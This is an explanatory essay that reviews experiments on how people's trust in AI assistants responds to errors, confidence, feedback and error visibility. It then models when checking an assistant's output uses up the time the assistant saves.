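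Anthis and colleagues expected the same pattern with their diagrams but did not find it. The tool erred on the simplest diagrams for half the participants and on the most complex ones for the other half. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain.

The two kinds of easy failure probably differed. The simplest diagram in the demonstration had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. Most people could draw either, so failing at three boxes may not seem much more foolish than failing at seven, whereas recommending baby food to someone who wants a car seat does seem foolish. The maths questions also varied much more in difficulty than the diagrams, from some that every test-taker got right to some that 92% got wrong.

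Anthis and colleagues also made the pattern of errors easy to notice. Their demonstration ran from the simplest diagram to the most complex, or the reverse, and all the failures were among either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Someone who sees that the tool fails only on simple diagrams can bid less on those and more on the rest, so the average bid need not fall. A parent who has seen Dewey answer the wrong question can't tell when it will happen again. The researchers suggest that people want tools to be predictable, whether or not they resemble a person. For example, people rely on calculators without hesitation, even though a calculator's abilities are very unlike a human's.

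Easy errors still had some effect in that study. In a questionnaire, participants who had seen the tool fail at simple diagrams lowered their general expectations of AI slightly more than those who had seen it fail at harder ones. After five errors, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams, while people who followed the subject did not. That comparison was exploratory, but people who followed the news would have heard by 2026 that AI fails at surprisingly simple things, so they may have stopped reading much into such errors.

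The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. The gap between 49% and 39% of parents is about 0.2 standard deviations, which would be roughly three cents per bid in the diagram experiment. Anthis and colleagues found a difference of one cent with a standard error of one cent, which is only weak evidence against a three-cent difference.

The parenting experiment probably applies better to the analyst, because a wrong figure in a brief usually has no visible pattern. Reporting an old quarter's net income is a mistake that a junior colleague might make. If the assistant had instead put a shoe company's revenue under a bank's name, the correction would have taken no longer, but the analyst would have been more tempted to stop using the assistant.

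### Being wrong with confidence

An assistant that gives a wrong figure with high confidence may lose more trust than one that gives it with low confidence. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) studied this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots in a short animation, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and then learned the answer. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time, and it was overconfident for some participants and underconfident for others.

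Li and Steyvers fitted a learning model to the judgments. Each participant has a level of baseline trust, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the AI is right). After each answer, baseline trust changes by

learning rate × (outcome − expectation)

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the expectation is the chance that the participant gave it beforehand. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after correct ones.

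Suppose a participant is 90% sure an answer is right. If it is wrong, baseline trust falls by 0.46 × 0.9, or 0.41. If it is right, baseline trust rises by 0.29 × 0.1, or 0.03. The error changes trust about 14 times as much as the correct answer, mostly because it is more surprising, since the learning rates differ only by a factor of 1.6. If nothing else changed, about a dozen correct answers at the same stated confidence would make up for the error, which is not far from the 20 correct diagnoses the spacecraft students needed. If the participant had given the answer only a 30% chance of being right, the same error would have lowered trust by just 0.14.

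With the underconfident AI, participants learned faster from correct answers (learning rate 0.51) than from wrong ones (0.14). In both cases, they adjusted baseline trust most after outcomes that showed how the AI's stated confidence had misled them. This is evidence against the idea that people lose trust in an AI simply because it makes mistakes.

Participants with the overconfident AI also didn't dismiss it. Their judgments went from 55% correct in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten because they learned to discount its stated confidence. In the fitted model, participants initially treated a stated confidence of 50% as a 65% chance of being right, and by the end those with the overconfident AI treated it as a 13% chance. They had no option to stop using the AI, but they also had little reason to, since its confidence was informative once they had learned to interpret it.

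This way of coping works only if the assistant is more confident about some things than others. If the analyst's assistant states all nine figures in the same confident tone, the analyst can't tell which ones to discount, and every wrong figure is a confident mistake. But in the betting game, five correct answers given with low confidence also lowered later earnings, from 5.2 cents per question to 4.2, while five confident errors lowered them to 4.0.

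### Carrying doubts into other tasks

Most people use the same assistant for several jobs, so an analyst who catches a wrong figure might also stop trusting the assistant's translations. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on grammar errors, travel plans and questions about pictures, in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. For each item, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next one right.

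Participants who ended one job with a belief 10 points lower started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points lower. Some of this link could arise because some people trust machines more than others do in every job. But the assistant's accuracy in the previous job, which the researchers set, also predicted starting beliefs in a statistical model that left out participants' own estimates. Carry-over was even greater in the betting game. When the AI gave confidently wrong answers only to maths questions or only to trivia, bets on that kind of question fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other kind fell by 0.53 cents.

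Trust seems to spread more widely than checking does, since the spacecraft students increased their checking only for the function that had failed. Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in regarding any carry-over as irrational on the grounds that accuracy in one job told participants nothing about accuracy in the next. Participants did not know how the researchers had set the accuracies, and if an assistant's abilities go together at all, poor grammar is some evidence of poor travel planning.

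Within each job, people changed their beliefs after each answer by about half as much, on average, as Bayes' rule implied they should. The researchers calculated the expected changes from what people had said at the start they would think if the assistant's next answer was right or wrong. The average combines reactions to right and wrong answers, so people may have reacted more fully to errors than to successes. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally overreact to what they see a machine do.

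Participants let the assistant answer more often when they thought it more accurate, but the relationship was weak. In the fitted model, lowering a participant's estimate of the assistant's accuracy by 10 points would reduce a 50% chance of letting it answer to about 46%. If that drop came from a different job and carried over to this one, it would reduce the chance by only one or two points. A caught error in the briefs should therefore rarely stop the analyst from using the assistant for translations.

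Over longer experience, though, judging an assistant by its general ability can push people toward using it for everything or for nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of maths questions. The AI got 66% right on both sets, while people got 78% on the easier set and 23% on the harder one, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard questions. Participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times, learning after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. They then decided which to use for each set from then on.

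When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of the 59 participants chose it for both sets, and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented the same AI as an impersonal "black box", 15% of 58 chose it for both sets, and 73% found the best policy. The researchers had picked success rates that would tempt people to overuse the AI, so the experiment did not test how many would stop using it altogether. But by the same reasoning, an analyst who thinks of the assistant as a careless colleague may stop using it after a few wrong figures, while one who thinks of it as a tool that is bad at one thing may look up the net income themselves and still use the assistant for the rest.

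## Does it matter more how often an assistant errs or whether its errors are seen?

In most experiments on people giving up an AI tool, including Anthis and colleagues' bidding experiment, participants saw every error, so the tool's actual error rate and the rate they observed were the same. An analyst notices only some errors, so the two rates can differ widely, and whether the analyst checks enough depends on which one they react to. The quality of the briefs is a separate matter, because errors the analyst misses still reach the reader.

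### What people react to

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied both how often an AI adviser was wrong and whether people found out. They gave students 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and the students got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a language model, which the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

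The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about, and the model was right about half the time. The third experiment randomly assigned students to receive ground-truth feedback or no feedback. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model was always wrong and every switch was a mistake. The table shows how often students switched.

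| Fifth question | Feedback | Model right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student sure and right | Yes | 67% | n/a | 21% |
| Student sure and right | No | 38% | n/a | 48% |

When students were told whether the model's answers were right, they followed a model with a good record much more often than one that had been wrong four times out of four. Without that feedback, the record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row favors the worse model, but chance could easily explain it.

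The third row also shows a drawback of feedback. Students who had learned that the model was right four times gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one 67% of the time, compared with 38% for students who got no feedback on an equally reliable model. Jones and colleagues did not test that comparison directly, but with about 50 students in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Feedback seems to have made people rely on the model more when its record was good and less when it was bad, so a good record left them more exposed to its first error.

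Reliance started high. In the first experiment, students who disagreed with the always-right model went with its answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. The rate fell from 77% to 54% for the half-right model and from 56% to 35% for the always-wrong one. The second experiment, which gave no feedback, found no such trends. In a fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online took advice from either a language model or another participant, all with feedback. In the first conversation, before the model had any record, participants went with its answer in 83% of disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models "is lost rather than gained". That is mostly right, although the 67% suggests that confirmed successes can add some trust.

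Students without feedback often resisted the model when it was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them of right answers 81% of the time and of wrong ones 48% of the time. But that resistance did not make them warier of the model in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the model was unreliable. An analyst who thinks a revenue figure looks odd, changes it from memory and moves on may learn as little about the assistant. An error probably has to be confirmed, not just suspected, before it changes how people treat the next answer.

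Even confirmed errors changed people's opinions more than their behaviour. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed it 61% of the time on questions they were unsure about. The researchers estimated that guessing would have produced about 40%.

These experiments are limited as evidence about work. The first three used students at one American university, nobody earned more for being right, and each person had only five short conversations. The model was trying to persuade people of wrong answers, unlike an assistant that copies an earlier quarter's net income by mistake. Most importantly, the researchers asked participants not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so. The results therefore show when people agree with an AI, but not when they check its answers.

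### Being told the error rate

People can also learn an error rate without seeing any particular error. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, told people a model's accuracy and later showed them how accurate it had been. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. The researchers told some people that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data and gave others no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model, so its actual error rate could not explain any difference between the groups.

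People who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than people who were told 60%, 70% or nothing. After 20 predictions, everyone saw their own score and the model's, which was 80%. The stated accuracy then mattered much less. Before the scores appeared, it explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, and afterwards 1.4%.

The third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the accuracy people observed. The model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 predictions, then made identical predictions for everyone. How often people followed those later predictions depended on the score they had seen, regardless of whether the researchers had described the model as 50% or 90% accurate. The description also had some effect. In the second experiment, with 757 people, being told 60% rather than 90% made no detectable difference once people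 had seen the model score 55%. In the third, where the descriptions were further apart, being told 50% rather than 90% still made a difference after the same score.

Yin and colleagues never told people which predictions were wrong, but a summary score still changed their behaviour, which suggests that catching an error is not essential. But people need to understand what the score means. An earlier study of deception detection, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), found that stating any accuracy, even 50%, raised people's trust in the machine's predictions. Explaining the 50% as a frequency removed most of the extra trust.

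An analyst whose assistant is advertised as 95% accurate would probably start from that number and then give more weight to experience. Participants in Yin and colleagues' study could learn from an accurate score because the researchers had marked every prediction, but the analyst knows only about the errors that somebody noticed.

### What the error rate does to the work

An assistant's error rate can strongly affect the quality of the result even when nobody reacts to it. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Caseworkers help people apply for public benefits, including SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. Each participant answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's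 suggestion beside every question. The researchers wrote the right and wrong suggestions beforehand, so they could set each caseworker's chatbot at one of ten accuracy levels from 53% to 100%. No caseworker learned which suggestions were wrong.

Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right. Accuracy rose by 8 percentage points with a chatbot that was 53% to 73% accurate, by 24 points with one that was 80% to 93% accurate, and by 27 points with one that was 96% to 100% accurate.

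Their behaviour, by contrast, hardly depended on the chatbot's accuracy. Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots, or between early and late questions. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. The median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without. Caseworkers whose chatbot got 21 of 45 questions wrong had little way of knowing it, and behaved much like those whose chatbot made no errors.

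Gosciak and colleagues then looked at the 35 questions for which they had both right and wrong suggestions. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the accuracy above which a chatbot would raise caseworkers' scores on each kind of question, assuming that right and wrong suggestions have the same effects however accurate the chatbot is overall.

| Questions | Correct without a suggestion | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to help |
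|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

Caseworkers had little accuracy to lose on hard questions, so even a poor chatbot helped. On easy ones, a right suggestion added only 10 points while a wrong one took away 45. There were only four easy questions, so the 81% is rough, but the pattern makes sense because someone who would usually have been right alone gains little from good advice and loses a lot by following bad advice. The analyst's task belongs in the top row because looking up three companies' figures is laborious but not difficult. An analyst working by hand would get nearly all of them right, so an unchecked assistant has to be right nearly all the time to avoid making the briefs worse.

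The most accurate chatbots also had the most unused advice. With suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate, caseworkers scored 76%, although accepting every suggestion would have scored at least 96%. Gosciak and colleagues attribute this to lack of trust and consider it a bigger problem than people following wrong suggestions. Both problems could arise because people can't tell good suggestions from bad ones, so they reject some good ones and follow some bad ones.

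*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) offers a hint of this. Misleading advice lowered accuracy from 51% to 34% in an art task for non-experts, and from 51% to 44% in a dermatology task for professionals. In the art task, people who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 trials where the AI was right (correlation −.42). They seem to have differed mainly in how much they listened to the AI, and less in how well they could tell when to listen.

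The error rate probably had a larger effect in the caseworker experiment than it would in ordinary work, because the researchers picked the most plausible wrong suggestions they could find and asked caseworkers not to use Google or other tools. In ordinary work, a caseworker could open the policy manual, and an analyst could open the filings. Whether they check often enough depends on what they believe about the error rate.

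### Two assistants compared

Suppose assistant A gets 10% of its briefs wrong, and the analyst learns of one in ten of those errors. Assistant B gets 2% wrong, and the analyst learns of every one, perhaps because B's briefs go to a client who complains. An analyst who counts only the errors they learn of will estimate A's error rate at 1% and B's at 2%.

With the same example values as before (5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with one that escapes), the analyst checks each of A's briefs for 0.8 minutes and each of B's for 4.3. The analyst should spend 12.3 minutes checking each of A's briefs, but underestimates A's error rate tenfold. By Lijo's over-trust formula, this mistake loses 33.5 minutes per brief. A would still look better on a timesheet, because its briefs take about one minute each to check and repair, while B's take more than four.

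A differs from B in both its error rate and its visibility. Changing one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Error rate | Errors noticed | Believed error rate | Checking per brief | Briefs sent out wrong | Total cost per brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1% | 0.8 min | 8.5% | 51.8 min |
| 10% | All | 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| 2% | 1 in 10 | 0.2% | 0 min | 2% | 12.0 min |
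| 2% | All | 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | 9.5 min |

Starting from A, cutting the error rate to 2% saves 40 minutes per brief, and making every error visible saves 33.5. Cutting the error rate only to 3% would save about as much as full visibility, and cutting it only to 5% would save much less. Once the error rate is 2%, making every error visible saves only another 2.5 minutes.

Making errors visible helps the people who read the briefs more than making errors rarer. Cutting A's error rate to 2% leaves 2% of briefs wrong, because the analyst sees almost no errors and stops checking. Making the errors visible leaves only 0.85% wrong, even though the assistant still errs five times as often. However, whoever pays for both the checking and the damage would prefer the assistant that errs less.

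The size of A's loss depends heavily on the assumption that the analyst notices one error in ten. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. If the analyst noticed that share of A's errors, over-trust would waste between 4.5 and 8 minutes per brief instead of 33.5.

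The loss also depends on the analyst assuming that the errors they notice are the only ones. An analyst who knew that they noticed only one error in ten could multiply their count by ten and spend the right amount of time checking A's briefs. Few users are likely to know what share of errors they notice, because measuring it requires searching for the ones they missed.

### How checking less makes an assistant look better

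An analyst who checks less also notices fewer errors, which lowers any estimate of the assistant's error rate based on caught errors. The example left out this effect because it held the chance of noticing an error fixed.

Suppose an assistant errs in 2% of briefs, nobody ever reports an escaped error, and after each long run of briefs the analyst takes the share with a caught error as the true rate. Even an analyst who starts with the right belief does badly:

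1. Believing 2%, they check for 4.3 minutes and find 58% of the errors, which amounts to an error in 1.15% of briefs.
2. Believing 1.15%, they check for 1.5 minutes and find 26% of the errors, or 0.53% of briefs.
3. Since 0.53% is below the break-even rate of 0.85%, they stop checking. They catch nothing more, and 2% of briefs go on reaching readers with a wrong figure.

The assistant never changed. Unlike the positive loop that Reichenbach and colleagues described, this one doesn't depend on the assistant being right, because a wrong brief that the analyst fails to catch is just as reassuring as a correct one.

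Not every assistant produces this collapse. If b is the break-even rate and q the true error rate, an analyst who believes p lets through a share b/p of the errors. The belief stops changing when it equals the rate of caught errors:

p = q × (1 − b/p)

This has a solution only if q is at least four times b, or 3.4% here. With an error rate of 10%, an analyst who starts near the truth settles at a belief of about 9% and checks for nearly 12 minutes, which is almost the right amount. If the error rate is below 3.4%, the analyst eventually stops checking, whatever they believed at the start. The assistants most likely to escape scrutiny this way are therefore fairly good ones, with error rates between 0.85% and 3.4%. They err often enough to be worth checking, but too rarely for brief checks to catch enough errors to keep the analyst checking.

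At error rates above 3.4%, the analyst's starting belief matters. For an assistant that errs in 10% of briefs, checking collapses if the analyst's initial estimate of the error rate is below 0.94% and recovers if it is above. The analyst who put A's error rate at 1% starts just above that threshold. Their 0.8-minute checks would find 15% of A's errors, and each catch would raise the estimate. But they would go through 66 briefs on average before the first catch and lose about 37 hours.

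Reports from readers can stop the collapse. If the assistant errs in 2% of briefs and readers report more than 42% of the errors that reach them, an analyst who has stopped checking will still hear about errors in more than 0.85% of briefs, and will start checking again.

This calculation assumes a user who follows a simple rule, and real people may do better. Many probably suspect that they miss some errors, and the students in Berlin kept checking no matter how often their aid was right. No experiment has followed users through the whole loop.

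### Rare errors are harder to find

People searching images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and the checking formula doesn't account for this. In one baggage-screening experiment, the share of targets people missed quadrupled when the share of simulated bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers, and others in which drivers noticed road hazards less often when hazards were rare.

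Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues' analysis suggests that people grow more reluctant to report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to inattention. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials and measured how often the participants' minds wandered. Inattention seems the more likely problem for someone checking briefs, because a wrong figure is unambiguous.

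Whatever causes people to miss more errors when errors are rare, the effect reduces the benefit of a better assistant. Suppose an assistant improves from errors in 10% of briefs to errors in 2%, and the analyst, who used to miss 10% of errors, now misses 40%. Those miss rates are in the range that search experiments have found for common and rare targets, respectively. The share of briefs that reach readers with an error then falls only from 1% to 0.8%. The analyst now catches an error in 1.2% of briefs, down from 9%, so the assistant looks seven or eight times as reliable as before, although it is only five times as reliable.

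Adding more checkers may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label images for training AI systems also missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Combining several people's labels usually reduced errors. But in one study where 10% of images contained targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and the combined labels missed even more. This happened because when each person misses most targets, the majority will nearly always vote that there is nothing there.

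Feedback made people in Caruso and colleagues' analysis even less willing to report rare targets, so telling checkers how they did is not a simple remedy either. As with Jones and colleagues' students, seeing a good record seems to have made them less vigilant. That is reasonable when the record is accurate, but it still makes the next error more likely to be missed.

### The experiment nobody has run

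No study appears to have varied an assistant's error rate and the visibility of its errors separately while measuring how much people check. Jones and colleagues came closest, but they compared advisers that were always right with advisers that were always wrong, and they measured agreement rather than checking. Gosciak and colleagues varied the error rate over a realistic range but hid the errors from everyone. Yazan and colleagues logged the pages people opened, but their chatbot was wrong about half the time and no one received feedback.

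The missing experiment would give people a long series of answers that they could check by looking them up. Either 10% or 1% of the answers would be wrong, and the experiment would reveal either every error or one in ten. The most informative comparison would be between people who see one in ten of the worse assistant's errors and people who see all of the better assistant's errors, because both groups would see an error in about 1% of answers. If people react only to the errors they see, the two groups should check equally often, and the first group should miss far more errors.

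The researchers could not fully control which errors participants saw, because participants who looked things up would find some on their own. People using the less accurate assistant would find more errors and might start to check more often. The speed of that change would show whether ordinary users can correct misplaced trust without anyone telling them that the assistant was wrong.

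## When does checking use up the time the assistant saves?

An analyst who reacts to a caught error by reading every later draft in full loses a third of the time the assistant could save on each brief (28 of 84 minutes). In other kinds of work, checking takes nearly as long as doing the job and can use up all the time the assistant saves.

### The three responses compared

These times come from a thought experiment by Lijo. To compare the three responses, suppose that a wrong brief still does 600 minutes' worth of damage once it gets out, that a full check finds every error, and that the analyst makes no mistakes when writing by hand. Full checking then takes 34 minutes a brief and writing by hand takes 90, whatever the assistant's error rate. Carrying on takes 6 minutes a brief, plus expected damage of another 6 minutes for each percentage point of the error rate. The total is 12 minutes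 a brief at an error rate of 1%, 66 at 10%, and 126 at 20%.

Reading the whole brief is therefore worthwhile when the error rate is above 28/600, or 4.7% (one wrong brief in 21). The earlier break-even rate of 0.85% was lower because it applied only to the first minute of checking. Between the two rates, it is worth checking for a few minutes but not reading the whole brief.

One caught error usually doesn't raise a sensible estimate of the error rate above 4.7%. Of the analysts compared earlier, the one who had already found one error in 100 briefs now estimates only 2%. The one whose 1% estimate was little more than a guess now estimates 10% and should start reading briefs in full. After 13 briefs without an error, that estimate falls back below 4.7%, so the caught error justifies about six hours of full reading, followed by shorter checks.

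An analyst who doesn't know the error rate might still choose full checking, because it wastes at most 28 minutes a brief. If the assistant errs in 20% of briefs, carrying on without full checking loses 92 minutes a brief by comparison, though most of that time is other people's.

Writing by hand is never the best option under these assumptions, and relaxing them doesn't change that much. If the analyst had to rewrite every faulty draft from scratch, writing by hand would be better only if more than 62% of drafts were faulty. If full checks missed three errors in ten, that threshold would be 31%. Mistakes in the handwritten briefs would raise both thresholds. Giving up the assistant over one wrong net income figure is therefore almost certainly a mistake in this job.

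### Why a small loss of trust can end delegation

Some people give up anyway, perhaps with good reason. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi show why in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, whose model, mentioned earlier, also lets the worker do the job by hand.

The worker chooses what share of jobs to delegate, d, and how much effort to put into checking, s. The worker alone gets a job right with probability p_w and the AI gets it right with probability p_a. A check with effort s catches an AI error with probability φ(s), and the worker then redoes the job. The overall chance of a correct result is

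(1 − d) × p_w + d × [p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w]

The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort of doing, checking and redoing the work. Both the chance of success and the expected effort change linearly with d, the share of jobs delegated, so delegating half the jobs is never better than both delegating all of them and delegating none. If delegating one job is worthwhile, so is delegating every job like it. This leaves three ways of working: doing everything by hand, delegating with checks, and delegating without checks. A worker who finds handwork and delegation almost equally good can switch completely from one to the other after a tiny change in how reliable they think the AI is. The change from unchecked to checked delegation can be gradual, because the worker can increase checking effort from zero.

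In the paper's default values, success is worth 14 units of effort more than failure, the worker is right 75% of the time, and the AI is right 65% of the time. Suppose a worker needs 1.75 units of effort to do a job and can't recognise the AI's errors at all. Delegating saves 1.75 units and loses an expected 14 × (0.75 − 0.65), or 1.4, so the worker delegates everything. If someone then points out an error and the worker lowers their estimate of the AI's accuracy from 65% to 60%, the expected loss rises to 2.1 units. That is more than the 1.75 units saved, so the worker does every job by hand.

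A second worker is just as fast, but their usual check catches about 70% of the AI's errors. By the paper's formulas, the same five-point drop in trust leads this worker to put about a tenth more effort into checking and to keep delegating everything. So a person's reaction to a caught error should depend on how well they can check. The analyst, who has the filings, resembles the second worker. A manager who receives a brief on a subject they don't understand resembles the first, and can do little except accept the assistant's work or do without it.

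The first worker's loss of trust is good for the employer. With the paper's default values, the employer loses nearly twice as much from a failure as the worker does, and bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. The employer was therefore losing about 2 units per job when the worker delegated without checking, even though the worker was right to prefer doing so. If the AI really was 65% reliable, the employer gained from the worker's overreaction to the error.

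The all-or-nothing choice depends on costs rising in proportion to the share of work delegated. When the researchers made the cost rise faster than that, some workers delegated only part of their work. When the researchers limited workers' time instead, some who would have preferred to do the work by hand no longer had time to, and because they were poor at checking, they delegated without checking. Catching an error might therefore not change what a worker does under a tight deadline.

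People also seem to make this choice separately for each kind of task. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university. Only one did not use language models at all, but 22 had stopped using them for particular tasks. One had stopped asking for sources after getting fabricated ones, because sifting through them would "take me as much time or more" than finding real ones. If that estimate was right, the tool would not have been worth using for that task however much the student trusted it. The interviews took place between May and September 2025, so they describe reactions to older models.

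### Review time and production time

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) argues that whether a tool is worth using depends on how long it takes to check an answer compared with how long it takes to produce one. A tool can be worth using even if someone reviews all of its output when checking is much quicker than producing, as in copying fixed fields out of a document, but not when checking takes nearly as long as deciding, as in work that depends heavily on judgment.

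*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated how long experts need to do a task by hand and to review an AI's draft of it, using 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand. Other experts spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded work on a task, and the paper used this as the review time. Reviewing therefore took 27% as long as doing the task.

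They then calculated what would happen if an expert asked a model for a draft, reviewed it, and did the whole task by hand if the draft wasn't good enough. With M minutes for the model to write, R minutes to review, H minutes by hand and a chance w that the draft is good enough, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

This is less than H only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, which is about 28% for these tasks. The researchers counted a draft as good enough if graders preferred it to a human expert's work.

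| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o falls well short of 28%, so using it would have slowed experts down. Trying again would have slowed them further, because each new draft would have taken another 109 minutes to review and had a one-in-eight chance of avoiding 404 minutes of work, an average saving of only about 50 minutes.

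All four models are old, but review time would limit the speed-up from a better model too. Lijo points out that even if every GPT-5 draft had been good enough, writing and reviewing a draft would have taken 113.5 minutes, so the speed-up could not have exceeded 3.56 times. A better model can't raise that limit much. Raising it substantially would require reviewing faster or skipping review for some of the work.

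By the same arithmetic, the assistant can speed up the briefs by at most 15 times if the analyst only skims them, and 2.6 times if the analyst checks them all in full. An employer who measures the speed-up would see most of it disappear after the caught error, even though the assistant still saves two thirds as many minutes as before.

The real speed-up from GPT-5 was probably well above 1.12 times. That figure holds only if experts redo every draft that graders didn't prefer. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the losing drafts, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only the drafts in those last two groups needed redoing, the speed-up would have been about 2.2 times. The review time is also uncertain, because graders compared several pieces of work, and someone reviewing a single draft might be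 quicker.

The calculation leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes that get through, as the researchers acknowledge. Experts rated about 3% of the losing drafts as catastrophic, or at most about 2% of all GPT-5's drafts. If preventing catastrophes were the only reason to review, spending 109 minutes on every draft would be worthwhile only if each catastrophe did as much harm as losing around 100 hours of work. A wrong diagnosis could quite possibly do that much harm, but an insulting email is much less likely to.

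Recorded times for experts who worked with an AI are more useful than this kind of calculation. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports them for the same 220 tasks. Experts who used 2026 versions of Claude took about 23% less time than experts who worked alone, counting the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. That is a speed-up of about 1.3 times, far below what would be possible if reviewing were the only work left to the expert.

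Some of the remaining time probably went into better work. Zeinali and colleagues also had an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, do the tasks alone, and an AI judge compared the results. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted experts only about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. The AI judge may favour writing that another AI helped with, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons. Different people also worked with and without Claude, so some of the 23% could reflect differences between them. The data don't show how much of the assisted time experts spent checking.

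### Faster, slower and more often wrong

When people save time by checking less, the calculation has to include the number of wrong answers. Lijo does this for the consultants mentioned earlier, to whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so using the AI saved time overall only if each wrong answer led to a loss of less than 11.5 / 0.245, or about 47 minutes. For consultants who had GPT-4 without the overview, the limit was 49 minutes.

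Forty-eight minutes is only a little longer than the unaided consultants took to solve the whole problem. A client who noticed the wrong answer at once and had someone redo the work would roughly break even, and a client who acted on it would almost certainly be worse off. The consultants' timesheets would still have shown an 18% to 30% improvement.

One radiology example suggests that reviewing can take a lot of time and still catch little. Huang and colleagues illustrated their model with records of one clinician diagnosing 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician was 32% faster with the AI. By the model's estimates, most of the remaining time went to checking, which took 62% as long as diagnosing unaided and caught only 9% of the AI's errors. But the 9% depends on a single X-ray. The AI alone got 14 cases completely right, the clinician with the AI got 15, and the clinician alone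 got 17. The time figures are firmer. While reviewing every case, this clinician could never have worked much more than 1.5 times as fast with the AI as without it.

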